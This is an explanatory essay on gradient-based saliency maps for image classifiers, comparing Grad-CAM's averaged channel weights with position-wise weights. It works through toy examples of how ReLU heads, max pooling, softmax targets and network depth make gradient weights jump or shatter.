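# Why gradients overreact to small activation changes, and what averaging them costs in saliency maps

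## What is a saliency weight, and how is it computed?

A saliency map is a picture, usually overlaid on an input image, that marks which parts of the image a neural network relied on to produce a particular output. If a network labels a photograph "boxer", the map for that label should be bright over the dog. Many methods for making these maps run a trained network on the image, take numbers from inside it, multiply each number by a saliency weight, and add up the products. The weight usually comes from a gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes when one of the internal numbers changes slightly.

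The best-known method of this kind, Grad-CAM, dates from 2016 and remains a default choice, at least in medical imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a 2026 scoping review, found Grad-CAM or a closely related method in 21 of its 32 studies. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, another 2026 review, found Grad-CAM in 9 of its 19 studies from that year.

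Grad-CAM averages its gradients before using them as weights, and people disagree about whether it should. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) argue that raw gradients overreact to small changes, and that averaging fixes this but loses fine detail. They are concerned with stability, meaning how little a map changes when the input or the network's internal values change slightly. Draelos and Carin (2020) are concerned with faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the network computed. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, they argue that the averaging itself makes the maps misleading.

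### Activations, scores and gradients

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks. The input image is a grid of pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. An activation is the number that one unit of the network outputs for a given input. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input, and each filter outputs one activation per position. The activation is high where the input matches the pattern the filter has learned to detect, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps an ear in a late one. Each filter produces one channel, and the grid of activations in that channel is called a feature map. A layer with 2048 channels therefore produces 2048 feature maps, all of the same size.

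Most layers pass their results through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(x, 0)$, leaving positive numbers unchanged and setting negative numbers to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of linear layers would amount to one linear function.

At the far end the network outputs one raw number per class, the class score (also called the logit). A softmax function then converts the scores $y_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

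$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}.$$

The head is the part of the network between a chosen layer and the class score.

Backpropagation computes gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output backwards. Suppose an activation $a$ feeds a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a - 1)$, and the class score is twice that unit's output. At $a = 1$, the ReLU receives 2 and outputs it unchanged, so the derivative of the score with respect to $a$ is $2 \times 1 \times 3 = 6$. At $a = 0.2$, the ReLU receives $-0.4$ and outputs zero, so the derivative is zero. One backward pass computes these derivatives for every activation in the network and every pixel, which is why gradient methods take little compute. The derivatives describe only the effect of tiny changes around this one input.

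### Gradients at the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built the simplest map of this sort. They start from a linear classifier, $y = w^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the list of pixel values and the size of each entry of $w$ tells how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like linear over its whole range. Near a given image $x_0$, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score at $x_0$:

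$$y(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Each pixel of a colour image has three values and so three derivatives. The map shows the largest absolute value among these derivatives, so bright pixels are the ones where a small change would move the score the most.

Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the raw class score rather than the probability. They give their reason when describing a related technique, which synthesises an image that maximises a class's score. A class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the result to concern only one class.

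These maps carry information about location. Simonyan and colleagues added a colour-segmentation step to turn them into bounding boxes and reached a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, using a network trained without object locations. The winner used fuller supervision and had an error of 29.9%. But pixel-level maps look noisy, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) complain in *Grad-CAM* that such maps are nearly identical for different classes, so the map for "cat" in a picture of a cat and a dog also highlights the dog.

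A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes to the score. In the linear score $y = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 4$, the gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, but $x_1$ contributes only 0.3 to the score and $x_2$ contributes 2. Draelos and Carin draw this distinction for ordinary regression, where the coefficients describe the model in general and the products of coefficient and input explain a particular prediction. Inside a network, the corresponding product is gradient times activation, which estimates how much an activation contributed to the class score. This estimate is exact in a linear model but an approximation of uncertain quality in a deep network.

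### Moving to a late layer

The remedy for noisy, class-blind maps was to use feature maps near the end of the network. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the usual shape of these networks with ResNet, a widely used image classifier in which the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows from one module to the next. Late feature maps thus have few positions but many channels, which respond to things like object parts. They also keep a spatial layout, which fully connected layers (where every unit receives every number from the layer before) discard. Selvaraju and colleagues call the last convolutional layers the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. When they applied their method to shallower layers of a ResNet, its ability to tell classes apart fell markedly.

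From here on, $A_k$ is the $m \times n$ feature map of channel $k$ in the chosen layer, $A_k(i,j)$ is its activation at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y$ is the raw score of the class in question.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, found a kind of network in which the weights need no calculation at all. It ends with global average pooling, a step that replaces each feature map by its mean, followed by one fully connected layer that multiplies each mean by a learned weight $u_k$ for the class and adds up the results. Leaving aside a constant bias term, the score is

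$$y = \sum_k u_k \, \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} \Big[ \sum_k u_k A_k(i,j) \Big].$$

The second form only swaps the order of the sums, but it makes the score an average over positions. The bracket is what position $(i,j)$ puts into that average, and a grid of these brackets is the Class Activation Map, or CAM. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooled value as a sum where the text speaks of an average. The two differ by the constant $mn$, which has no effect on the look of the map.)

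ResNet was designed with this ending. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the network, describes a final global average pooling layer and a fully connected layer with 1000 outputs, one per ImageNet class. Older networks such as VGGnet and AlexNet do not have this ending, so to get CAMs from them, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, add a pooling layer, and retrain. The resulting CAMs therefore explain the modified networks, not the originals. VGGnet's top-1 classification error also rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%.

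### Why the maps are coarse

*Wise-SrNet* (2021) gives $7 \times 7 \times 2048$ as a typical size for the last feature maps, so pooling averages 49 values per channel. The finished saliency map also has 49 values, one per position. The input image is commonly 224 by 224 pixels, so each value in the map covers a tile of 32 by 32 pixels.

Software fills the space between grid values by upsampling. In the common bilinear version, each displayed pixel is a weighted mean of the nearest grid values, with closer ones counting for more. Jalwana and colleagues calculate that interpolation generates 99.9% of the values in such a map. Much of the soft, round look of the blobs in published heatmaps comes from this step, so a viewer can't infer from a blob's smooth edge that the network's reliance on the image tapered off there. Draelos and Carin accept upsampling because typical convolutional networks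 preserve spatial relationships, so that the top left of the grid corresponds to the top left of the image. This justifies the position of the blobs, but upsampling doesn't add any information finer than the grid.

A finer grid seems to improve localisation. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, which raised the grid from $7 \times 7$ to $14 \times 14$. Top-5 localisation error on ImageNet fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, although top-5 classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They attribute the difference to the grid. That is plausible, but they also added a convolutional layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grid's effect.

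### Channel weights and position-wise weights

Grad-CAM extends CAM to networks with any differentiable head, without surgery or retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues run the image through the network, pick a class, and backpropagate from its raw score to the chosen convolutional layer. This yields one gradient for every activation:

$$G_k(i,j) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}.$$

They then average the gradients of each channel over all positions to get its channel weight, a single number for the whole feature map, and use the channel weights to add up the feature maps:

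$$w_k = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} G_k(i,j), \qquad \text{Grad-CAM map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big).$$

The ReLU here has nothing to do with the ones inside the network. It deletes positions with a negative total, since these probably speak for some other class, and Selvaraju and colleagues report poorer localisation without it. Practitioners then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and upsample it. (Jalwana and colleagues print the divisor as $m+n$ instead of $mn$, presumably a misprint. Rescaling would hide the difference anyway.)

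The choice between score and probability comes back at this point, and for Grad-CAM one can say exactly what it does. Let $E_c$ be the map for class $c$ computed from the raw score, before the final ReLU. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the map computed from the probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j \,(E_c - E_j).$$

A map computed from the class probability leaves out any region that counts equally for every class, while a map from the raw score keeps it. This can help explain why the network chose a boxer over a cat. But the formula also multiplies the map by probabilities, which can be tiny. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a VGG-16 network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for the raw boxer score still highlighted the dog. By the formula, a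 map from the boxer probability would have been roughly $10^{-20}$ times the boxer map minus the airliner map. That is almost zero, and rescaling it would show what favours boxer over airliner, not what supports boxer on its own. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) leans towards probabilities for gradient methods but suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores, because it is prone to vanishing gradients.

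The alternative to a channel weight is to skip the averaging. Every activation then gets its own gradient as its position-wise weight, and the map is

$$\sum_k G_k \odot A_k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. This is gradient times activation, summed over channels. Draelos and Carin call it HiResCAM and give it the same ReLU and rescaling as Grad-CAM for display. In a layer of size $7 \times 7 \times 2048$, Grad-CAM uses 2048 distinct weights and the position-wise map uses 100,352. The resulting map is still 7 by 7, so the "high resolution" in the name refers to the weights and not to the grid.

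Whether any of this changes the picture depends on the head. If the head consists of global average pooling and one fully connected layer, every activation in channel $k$ enters the score with the same factor, and so

$$G_k(i,j) = \frac{u_k}{mn}$$

at every position. Averaging 49 copies of one number gives back that number. Draelos and Carin conclude that CAM, Grad-CAM and the position-wise map, taken at the last convolutional layer, are then identical once rescaled. (Selvaraju and colleagues equate the channel weight with $u_k$ itself, which is right up to the constant $mn$.) An ordinary ResNet falls under this rule.

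With other heads the gradients can differ from place to place. A fully connected layer that receives the feature maps without pooling, for instance, has a separate learned weight for each position of each map. Take a single channel on a 2 by 2 grid:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean of the gradients is 0.2, so before the ReLU the two formulas give

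$$wA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G \odot A = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & -0.2 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both maps peak in the top left corner, but the position-wise map peaks much more sharply. In the top right corner, the maps have opposite signs, so the same activation counts for the class under the channel weight and against it under the position-wise weight.

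## How can a small change in an activation produce a large change in its weight?

Jalwana and colleagues acknowledge that using a single weight per channel loses information, because activations in a feature map differ in importance. But they advise against plain position-wise weights, because gradients are so sensitive to small variations that "even a small activation change can result in (a misleading) exaggerated weight alteration".

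The paper gives no measurement, derivation or citation where it makes this claim. Its survey of earlier methods does mention noise-sensitive gradients and cites remedies such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. But *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) deals with gradients at the pixels. It conjectures that pixel maps look noisy because the derivatives of the class score fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and it points out that a network built from ReLUs generally has no continuous derivative. A pixel's gradient passes through every layer of the network, whereas the gradients used to compute Grad-CAM's weights pass only through the head, which may contain no ReLUs.

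So the claim is really about the head. Once the activations in the chosen layer have their values, the earlier layers have no further say in the score or in its gradient. Write $A$ for all the activations in the layer, $G(A)$ for their gradients and $\delta$ for a small change in the activations. If the head is smooth, then

$$G(A + \delta) \approx G(A) + H(A)\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the class score with respect to each pair of activations. It measures how curved the head is. A head with no curvature has weights that never move, and a gently curved head has weights that move in proportion to $\delta$. At a kink the second derivative doesn't exist and the weights can jump.

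### Linear heads

Suppose the head is one fully connected layer that receives the feature maps without pooling. The class score is then

$$y = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} W_k(i,j)\,A_k(i,j) + b,$$

and differentiating gives $G_k(i,j) = W_k(i,j)$. This learned weight is the same for every image. One can double an activation or set it to zero without moving its weight at all. The weight $u_k/(mn)$ of a head with global average pooling is a constant too. For these heads $H = 0$, and the claim of Jalwana and colleagues is false if the weights come from the raw class score.

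This is the usual case in the networks at issue. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks with the pooled ending. Jalwana and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG16, and only VGG16 has hidden layers in its head. The usage example published with their code loads a ResNet-18 and takes the maps at "layer4", the last module before the pooling. For a 224 by 224 pixel input, the raw-score weight there is $u_k/49$ whatever the image contains.

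The objection also doesn't apply to the setting in which Draelos and Carin argue for position-wise weights. They guarantee faithfulness only for networks that end in a single fully connected layer, with the map taken at the last convolutional layer. There, the weights may differ greatly between positions, but they don't change with the activations. For heads with several layers, Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for their method or for Grad-CAM.

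"The last convolutional layer" is ambiguous, because a network usually applies one more ReLU between that layer's raw output and the pooling. The argument above needs the feature map after that ReLU. In a ResNet, the final module adds a shortcut value $s$, carried over from the module's input, to the convolution's normalised output $c$, and then applies the ReLU. Taking the map at $c$ gives a weight of $u_k/(mn)$ where $c + s$ is positive and zero where it is negative. With $c = 2$, a shift in $s$ from $-2.01$ to $-1.99$ raises the weight from zero to $u_k/(mn)$, and gradient times activation from zero to $2u_k/(mn)$.

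The module's output, "layer4", comes after the ReLU and avoids this. The CAM examples in MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, also take the maps after the ReLU, at "layer4" in a ResNet-type network and at "class_layers.relu" in a DenseNet. This choice matters less where a ReLU acts directly on the map, with no shortcut or bias in between. The weight still jumps when the activation passes zero, but it multiplies an activation of almost zero, so the product hardly changes.

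### ReLU layers in the head

A head with a hidden layer of ReLUs behaves differently. Let $a$ be the list of all activations in the chosen layer, and let hidden unit $h$ have incoming weights $r_h$, bias $b_h$ and outgoing weight $v_h$ to the class score. Then

$$y = \sum_h v_h \max(0,\; r_h \cdot a + b_h), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = \sum_{h \text{ on}} v_h\, r_h.$$

The second sum runs only over the units that are on, meaning those that receive a positive number.

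While the same units stay on, the gradient is a sum of constants. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) states more generally that, as long as no ReLU switches, the network is linear and the gradient of each output is a row of a fixed matrix. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) describes the geometry. Each pattern of on and off units covers one region of the input space, and these regions are convex polyhedra (solids with flat faces and no dents) that don't overlap. Both papers concern whole networks with pixels or other data as input, but the same description applies to a head because it is itself a network whose inputs are activations.

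Within a region, then, the weights are constant, as in a linear head. When the activations cross a boundary of the region, some unit $h$ switches on or off, and the gradient jumps by $v_h r_h$. This changes the weight of every activation that feeds unit $h$, including those whose values stayed the same.

A head with two positions and one hidden unit is enough to show the effect:

$$y = a_1 + 5\max(0,\; a_2 - 1).$$

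The first activation goes straight into the score. The second contributes only by the amount that it exceeds 1, multiplied by 5.

| Hidden unit | $(a_1, a_2)$ | Score $y$ | Gradient | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0) |
| On | (1.00, 1.01) | 1.05 | (1, 5) | (1.00, 5.05) |

Between the two rows, $a_2$ rises by 0.02 and the score by 0.05. In the position-wise map, the second position goes from having no importance to having five times the importance of the first. This is the kind of change Jalwana and colleagues have in mind, and it shows that their claim can hold.

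It also shows that the weight is constant on either side of a single threshold and jumps there, so "extremely sensitive" is an odd description. The size of the jump depends on the network's parameters, not on how far the activation moved. A rise from 0.9999 to 1.0001, a hundred times smaller, would have produced the same jump. A rise from 1.01 to 2.01, fifty times larger, would have left the weight at 5.

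The products in the second row add up to 6.05, while the score is 1.05. The missing $-5$ is the hidden unit's bias of $-1$ multiplied by 5. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) published an earlier version of this example in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, using a single ReLU with a bias of $-10$. When its input $x$ exceeds 10 by a small $\epsilon$, the product of gradient and input jumps from zero to $10 + \epsilon$, with $-10$ going to the bias, although the unit's output is only $\epsilon$. They treat the jump as an artefact of discontinuous gradients and propose a different way of assigning credit. Knowing how the 5.05 arises doesn't settle whether the second position in the table deserves it.

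Random noise can throw the switch too. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, work this out for networks that forecast the weather. If a unit receives $x$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$, its average output is

$$x\,\Phi(x/\tilde\sigma) + \tilde\sigma\,\varphi(x/\tilde\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a given point. This is positive even for negative $x$, since the noise sometimes turns the unit on. In the first row of the table, the hidden unit receives $-0.01$. Noise in $a_2$ with a standard deviation of 0.02 would turn it on in about 31% of draws. Its average output would be only about 0.004, but in each of those draws the weight on $a_2$ would be 5. Essafouri and colleagues call the gradient paths that open in this way "structurally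 incorrect". That seems too harsh, or at least incomplete. For the noisy input the unit really is on and its gradient is the right one, and the gradient is wrong only as a description of the clean input.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, illustrate this with a two-input network whose decision boundary consists of nearly straight pieces. Near a corner of the boundary, a slight change to the input turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical. They also searched for small image changes that would alter a saliency map as much as possible. The usual method is to differentiate the map and follow its slope. For a gradient map in a ReLU network, that slope is zero because the gradient is constant within each region, so it doesn't indicate whether a face of the region is nearby. They therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during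 the search. The images they found also altered the maps of the original ReLU network.

This doesn't establish how often the weights jump in practice. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for analyses of training. Any argument that assumes a uniform bound on second derivatives fails once units may switch, in a network of any depth, but this doesn't imply that a trained ReLU network is unstable. To judge the effect on a saliency map, one would need to know how close the activations lie to a face and how large the jump is compared with the rest of the gradient.

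*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) addresses the distance from an input to a face. Its algorithms compute a radius around a given input within which the derivatives provably stay stable, and it adds a training criterion that enlarges these stable regions. In the two-position example, the distance from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to the face is 0.01. The paper also distinguishes a gradient's stability from its size, since a stable gradient can be large or small. For example, at $(1, 3)$ the weight on $a_2$ is 5, and $a_2$ would have to fall by 2 before that weight changed.

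The toy head probably exaggerates the size of the jump, because it has only one hidden unit, and switching that unit changes the whole gradient. VGG16's head has two hidden layers of 4096 units each, and the gradient sums over all the paths through units that are on. Switching off one unit in the first hidden layer removes one term of many, so the weights move only a little unless that term is unusually large or many units switch together. But there are a great many faces to cross. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* reports that the number of regions in trained networks typically grows as a power of the number of ReLUs. The exponent is the number of input dimensions, and VGG16's head receives 25,088 activations. Taking the map at an earlier layer in any of these networks puts more ReLUs into the head, even in a ResNet whose last layers are linear.

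### Max pooling

Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in a window, so the others can't affect the score. The largest receives the whole gradient and the others receive zero. If the two largest are nearly equal, a slight change in either can shift the whole gradient from one to the other.

For example, a channel might have two positions, a head that keeps the larger activation, and a class weight of 3. With activations $(2.00, 1.99)$, the score is 6.00, the gradient is $(3, 0)$, and gradient times activation is $(6.00, 0)$. Raising the second activation to 2.01 changes the score to 6.03, the gradient to $(0, 3)$, and the product to $(0, 6.03)$. The total credit has hardly changed, but all of it has moved to the other position. The mean gradient is 1.5 in both cases, so a channel weight computed from it would not change.

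The size of the pooling window limits how far the weight can move. VGG16 applies 2 by 2 max pooling after its last convolutional layer, shrinking the grid from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7. If one takes the map before this step, at most 49 of the 196 positions in each channel have a nonzero position-wise weight. When a different activation becomes the largest in its window, the weight moves at most one grid cell horizontally and one vertically. Each cell spans 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so the shift is hard to notice once software has upsampled the map. A head that takes the maximum over the whole feature map could move the weight from one corner of the image to the opposite one. If one takes VGG16's map after the pooling step, the head no longer includes the maximum, which removes this source of jumps, although the ReLUs remain.

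Max pooling is one of Essafouri and colleagues' main explanations for why gradients drift to the wrong place. When noise in a background region rises above the true signal, the pooling layer passes the gradient to the background. Their gradients go back to the input and can cross several pooling layers, so small displacements can add up. Gradients for a map at a late layer cross fewer pooling layers, or none.

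### Smooth activation functions

If the head contains neither ReLUs nor maxima, its gradient has no jumps. The change in the weights then obeys a simple limit:

$$\|G(A+\delta) - G(A)\| \;\le\; \max\|H\| \cdot \|\delta\|.$$

Here $\max\|H\|$ is the greatest curvature between $A$ and $A + \delta$, and the double bars denote overall size. Halving the change in the activations halves the most the weights can change. The weights' reaction is "exaggerated" if the curvature is large.

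*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a bound on the Hessian from the network's weights and from the steepest slope and sharpest bend of its activation function. As an example it uses softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right), \qquad |\sigma'(x)| \le 1, \qquad |\sigma''(x)| \le \frac{\beta}{4}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply softplus bends. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound on its second derivative goes to infinity.

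With softplus in the two-position example, the weight on $a_2$ changes smoothly instead of jumping. It becomes $5/(1 + e^{-\beta(a_2 - 1)})$ and can change by at most $5 \times (\beta/4) \times 0.02$.

| Activation function | Weight at $a_2 = 0.99$ | Weight at $a_2 = 1.01$ | Change | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 2.38 | 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 1.34 | 3.66 | 2.31 | 2.5 |
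| Softplus, $\beta = 1000$ | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25 |
| ReLU | 0 | 5 | 5 | none |

A smooth head can therefore overreact nearly as badly as a ReLU head. At $\beta = 1000$ the weight changes continuously, but it still goes from almost 0 to almost 5 over the same 0.02 change in activation. Smoothness helps only if the bend is wide compared with the expected changes in the activations.

A wide bend also changes the network's output. With $\beta = 10$, the score at $(1.00, 0.99)$ is 1.32 instead of 1.00, because softplus outputs a positive value even below the threshold. Someone who swaps the activation function only to compute the map therefore gets a stable explanation of a slightly different network. Training with softplus from the start avoids this mismatch, but the guarantee in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that maps are more robust at small $\beta$ holds only for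 networks whose weights have the same overall size, and training could offset a wider bend with larger weights.

Practitioners rescale their maps, so changes in the gradient's direction matter more to them than changes in its length. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) isolates the direction by considering the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so moving along the surface turns the gradient only as fast as the surface bends. The paper bounds the change in the normalised gradient by the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In a ReLU network, the surface has flat faces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite.

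Attention layers, which let each part of an input draw information from the others in varying proportions, are also smooth, but Essafouri and colleagues still expect them to have unstable gradients. Their stronger argument is that the mixing proportions appear as a factor in the gradient, so anything that shifts the proportions also shifts the gradient. The size of that shift depends on the trained weights, and they describe this part of their analysis as diagnostic and not as a formal proof. They also cite an earlier proof that standard attention has no overall limit on how steeply its output can change, but this alone does little to show that the gradient is unstable. The function $x^2$ also has no limit on its steepness, yet its slope changes by only 2 when $x$ changes by 1.

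### Probabilities as the target

With a linear head, the weights are fixed only if they are derivatives of the raw class score. Some software differentiates the class probability instead, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* points to a Grad-CAM implementation that does this. Jalwana and colleagues define their weights as derivatives of an entry in the network's "prediction vector", which could mean either the raw score or the probability.

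Let $g_l$ be the gradient of class score $l$ with respect to the activations. The derivative of the softmax probability $p_c$ with respect to score $l$ is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ if $l$ is the class $c$ itself and $-p_c p_l$ otherwise. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c\Big(g_c - \sum_l p_l\, g_l\Big).$$

Averaging this over positions and then multiplying by the activations leads to the theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* about maps made from probabilities. In a linear head, every $g_l$ is constant, but the probabilities depend on the activations, so the weights change when the activations do.

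With two classes, the formula simplifies to $p_c(1-p_c)(g_c - g_{\text{other}})$. Suppose the raw score of class $c$ is 5 higher than the other class's score. Then $p_c$ is 99.3% and the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.0066. If the difference grows to 6, the factor falls to 0.0025, and every weight shrinks by a factor of 2.7. The final map stays the same because rescaling it cancels this common factor (unless the numbers become so small that rounding errors dominate).

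A finished map can change only when there are at least three classes. Separating the class $c$ from its rivals makes this visible:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c(1-p_c)\Big[g_c - \sum_{l \neq c} \frac{p_l}{1-p_c}\, g_l\Big].$$

The factor in front cancels in the rescaling as before. The bracket is the gradient of class $c$ minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients, with each weighted by its class's share of the remaining probability. So the map for "boxer" can change because "bullmastiff" has become more probable relative to "tiger cat", even if all three gradients and the probability of "boxer" stay the same.

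Suppose that the gradients at some activation are 2 for boxer, 3 for bullmastiff and 0 for tiger cat. If the two rivals are equally probable, the bracket is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and the activation counts for boxer. If the bullmastiff's raw score rises by 1 relative to the cat's, its share of the rivals' probability rises from 50% to 73%. The bracket becomes $2 - 2.19 = -0.19$, and the activation counts against boxer. The sign would flip even if the two rivals together held only 1% of the total probability. The bracket changes smoothly, so a small shift in the scores shifts it only slightly, unlike in the ReLU example, where the jump did not depend on the size of the activation change.

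The same formula explains a result in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, which compares maps computed from the probability $p_c$ with maps computed from $\log p_c$ for one image and a VGG19 network. The two Grad-CAM maps looked almost the same. The gradient of $\log p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, so the maps differ only by a positive factor and should be identical after rescaling.

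Going back to raw scores makes the weights of a linear head constant again, but their values are partly arbitrary. The same paper notes that adding the same quantity to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the input. For example, if we subtract three times some activation from every class score, the probabilities stay the same for every image, but the activation's raw-score weight for boxer falls from 2 to $-1$, so its contribution to the boxer map changes sign. The usual training loss is the same for both versions because it depends only on the probabilities, though a penalty on large weights would favour one of them.

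## How unstable are the gradients of real deep networks?

A deep network contains so many ReLUs that almost any change to its input switches some of them. How much this disturbs the gradient depends on the network's depth. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) shows that in ReLU networks with random weights, the gradients at different inputs become less alike as the number of layers grows. In a deep enough network, the gradient at one input doesn't help predict the gradient at another, and the paper calls such gradients shattered.

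### Why depth shatters gradients

Their simplest demonstration uses a network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They plot the gradient of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. If every unit were linear, the plot would be a horizontal line.

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit that switches on as the input rises adds its outgoing weight, a random number, to the gradient. The gradient therefore follows a random walk as the input rises, and its plot resembles brown noise, in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step. Neighbouring inputs still have similar gradients because each unit adds only a little.

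With 24 layers, the plot resembles white noise. Gradients at neighbouring inputs appear unrelated, even though the inputs are only 0.016 apart, or 0.4% of the range. A 50-layer residual network (one with shortcuts, like ResNet) falls in between. Its gradients keep some structure, whereas those of a plain 50-layer network look like pure noise.

Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A path leads from a given unit to the output through one unit in each layer between them, and it is active if all its units are on. The gradient is the sum, over all active paths, of the product of each path's weights. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, so the products for two different paths are uncorrelated. Two inputs therefore have correlated gradients only to the extent that the same paths are active for both.

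Suppose that each input turns on half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both inputs. With $L$ layers of $N$ units there are $N^L$ paths. Of these, $N^L/2^L$ are active for a given input and $N^L/4^L$ are active for both, so the correlation is

$$\frac{N^L/4^L}{N^L/2^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

Shortcuts slow this decay because they have no units that can switch off. With the usual scaling of the random weights, a ReLU layer adds 1 to the variance of the gradient and ½ to the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs. The shortcut adds 1 to both, so each module multiplies the correlation by $(1 + \tfrac12)/(1 + 1) = \tfrac34$, which gives $(3/4)^L$ after $L$ modules.

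Batch normalisation slows the decay in residual networks much further. It rescales the numbers a unit receives so that they have mean zero and variance one across a batch of images. The signal on the shortcut grows from module to module, but normalisation shrinks it before it enters each branch, so each further module changes the total by a smaller proportion. The correlation is then roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ multiplies the branch beside the shortcut and equals 1 in an ordinary ResNet.

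| Layers $L$ | Plain network | Residual, no batch normalisation | Residual with batch normalisation, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 50 | about $10^{-15}$ | about $10^{-6}$ | 0.14 |
| 100 | about $10^{-30}$ | about $10^{-13}$ | 0.10 |

The last column is approximate. For $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 layers, the short formula gives a correlation of 1, while the full calculation gives 0.7.

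These correlations are limited evidence about saliency maps because they assume that half of the units are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as independent coin flips would produce. That may suit two unrelated photographs, but a photograph and a slightly altered copy turn on mostly the same units. If a fraction $q$ of the units that are on for one input stay on for the other, the same counting gives a correlation of $q^L$. With $q = 0.99$, this is 0.98 after two layers and 0.61 after 50. With $q = 0.9$, it is 0.81 after two layers and 0.005 after 50. Depth can therefore amplify a small amount of switching, but the theorem doesn't determine how much switching a small change causes. Only the grid experiment provides evidence on that, and its network takes a single number as input. Balduzzi and colleagues also found shattering in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection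 of small photographs in ten classes, but they compared the gradients of different images.

The results also describe networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but leave open how shattering and training interact. In their training experiments, a plain ReLU network with 198 layers ended up below the 40% accuracy of a linear baseline on CIFAR-10, while a similarly deep network initialised to behave linearly did about as well as a residual network. This offers some reason for optimism about saliency maps in practice, because if badly shattered gradients prevent a network from learning, few of the networks people want to explain will have them.

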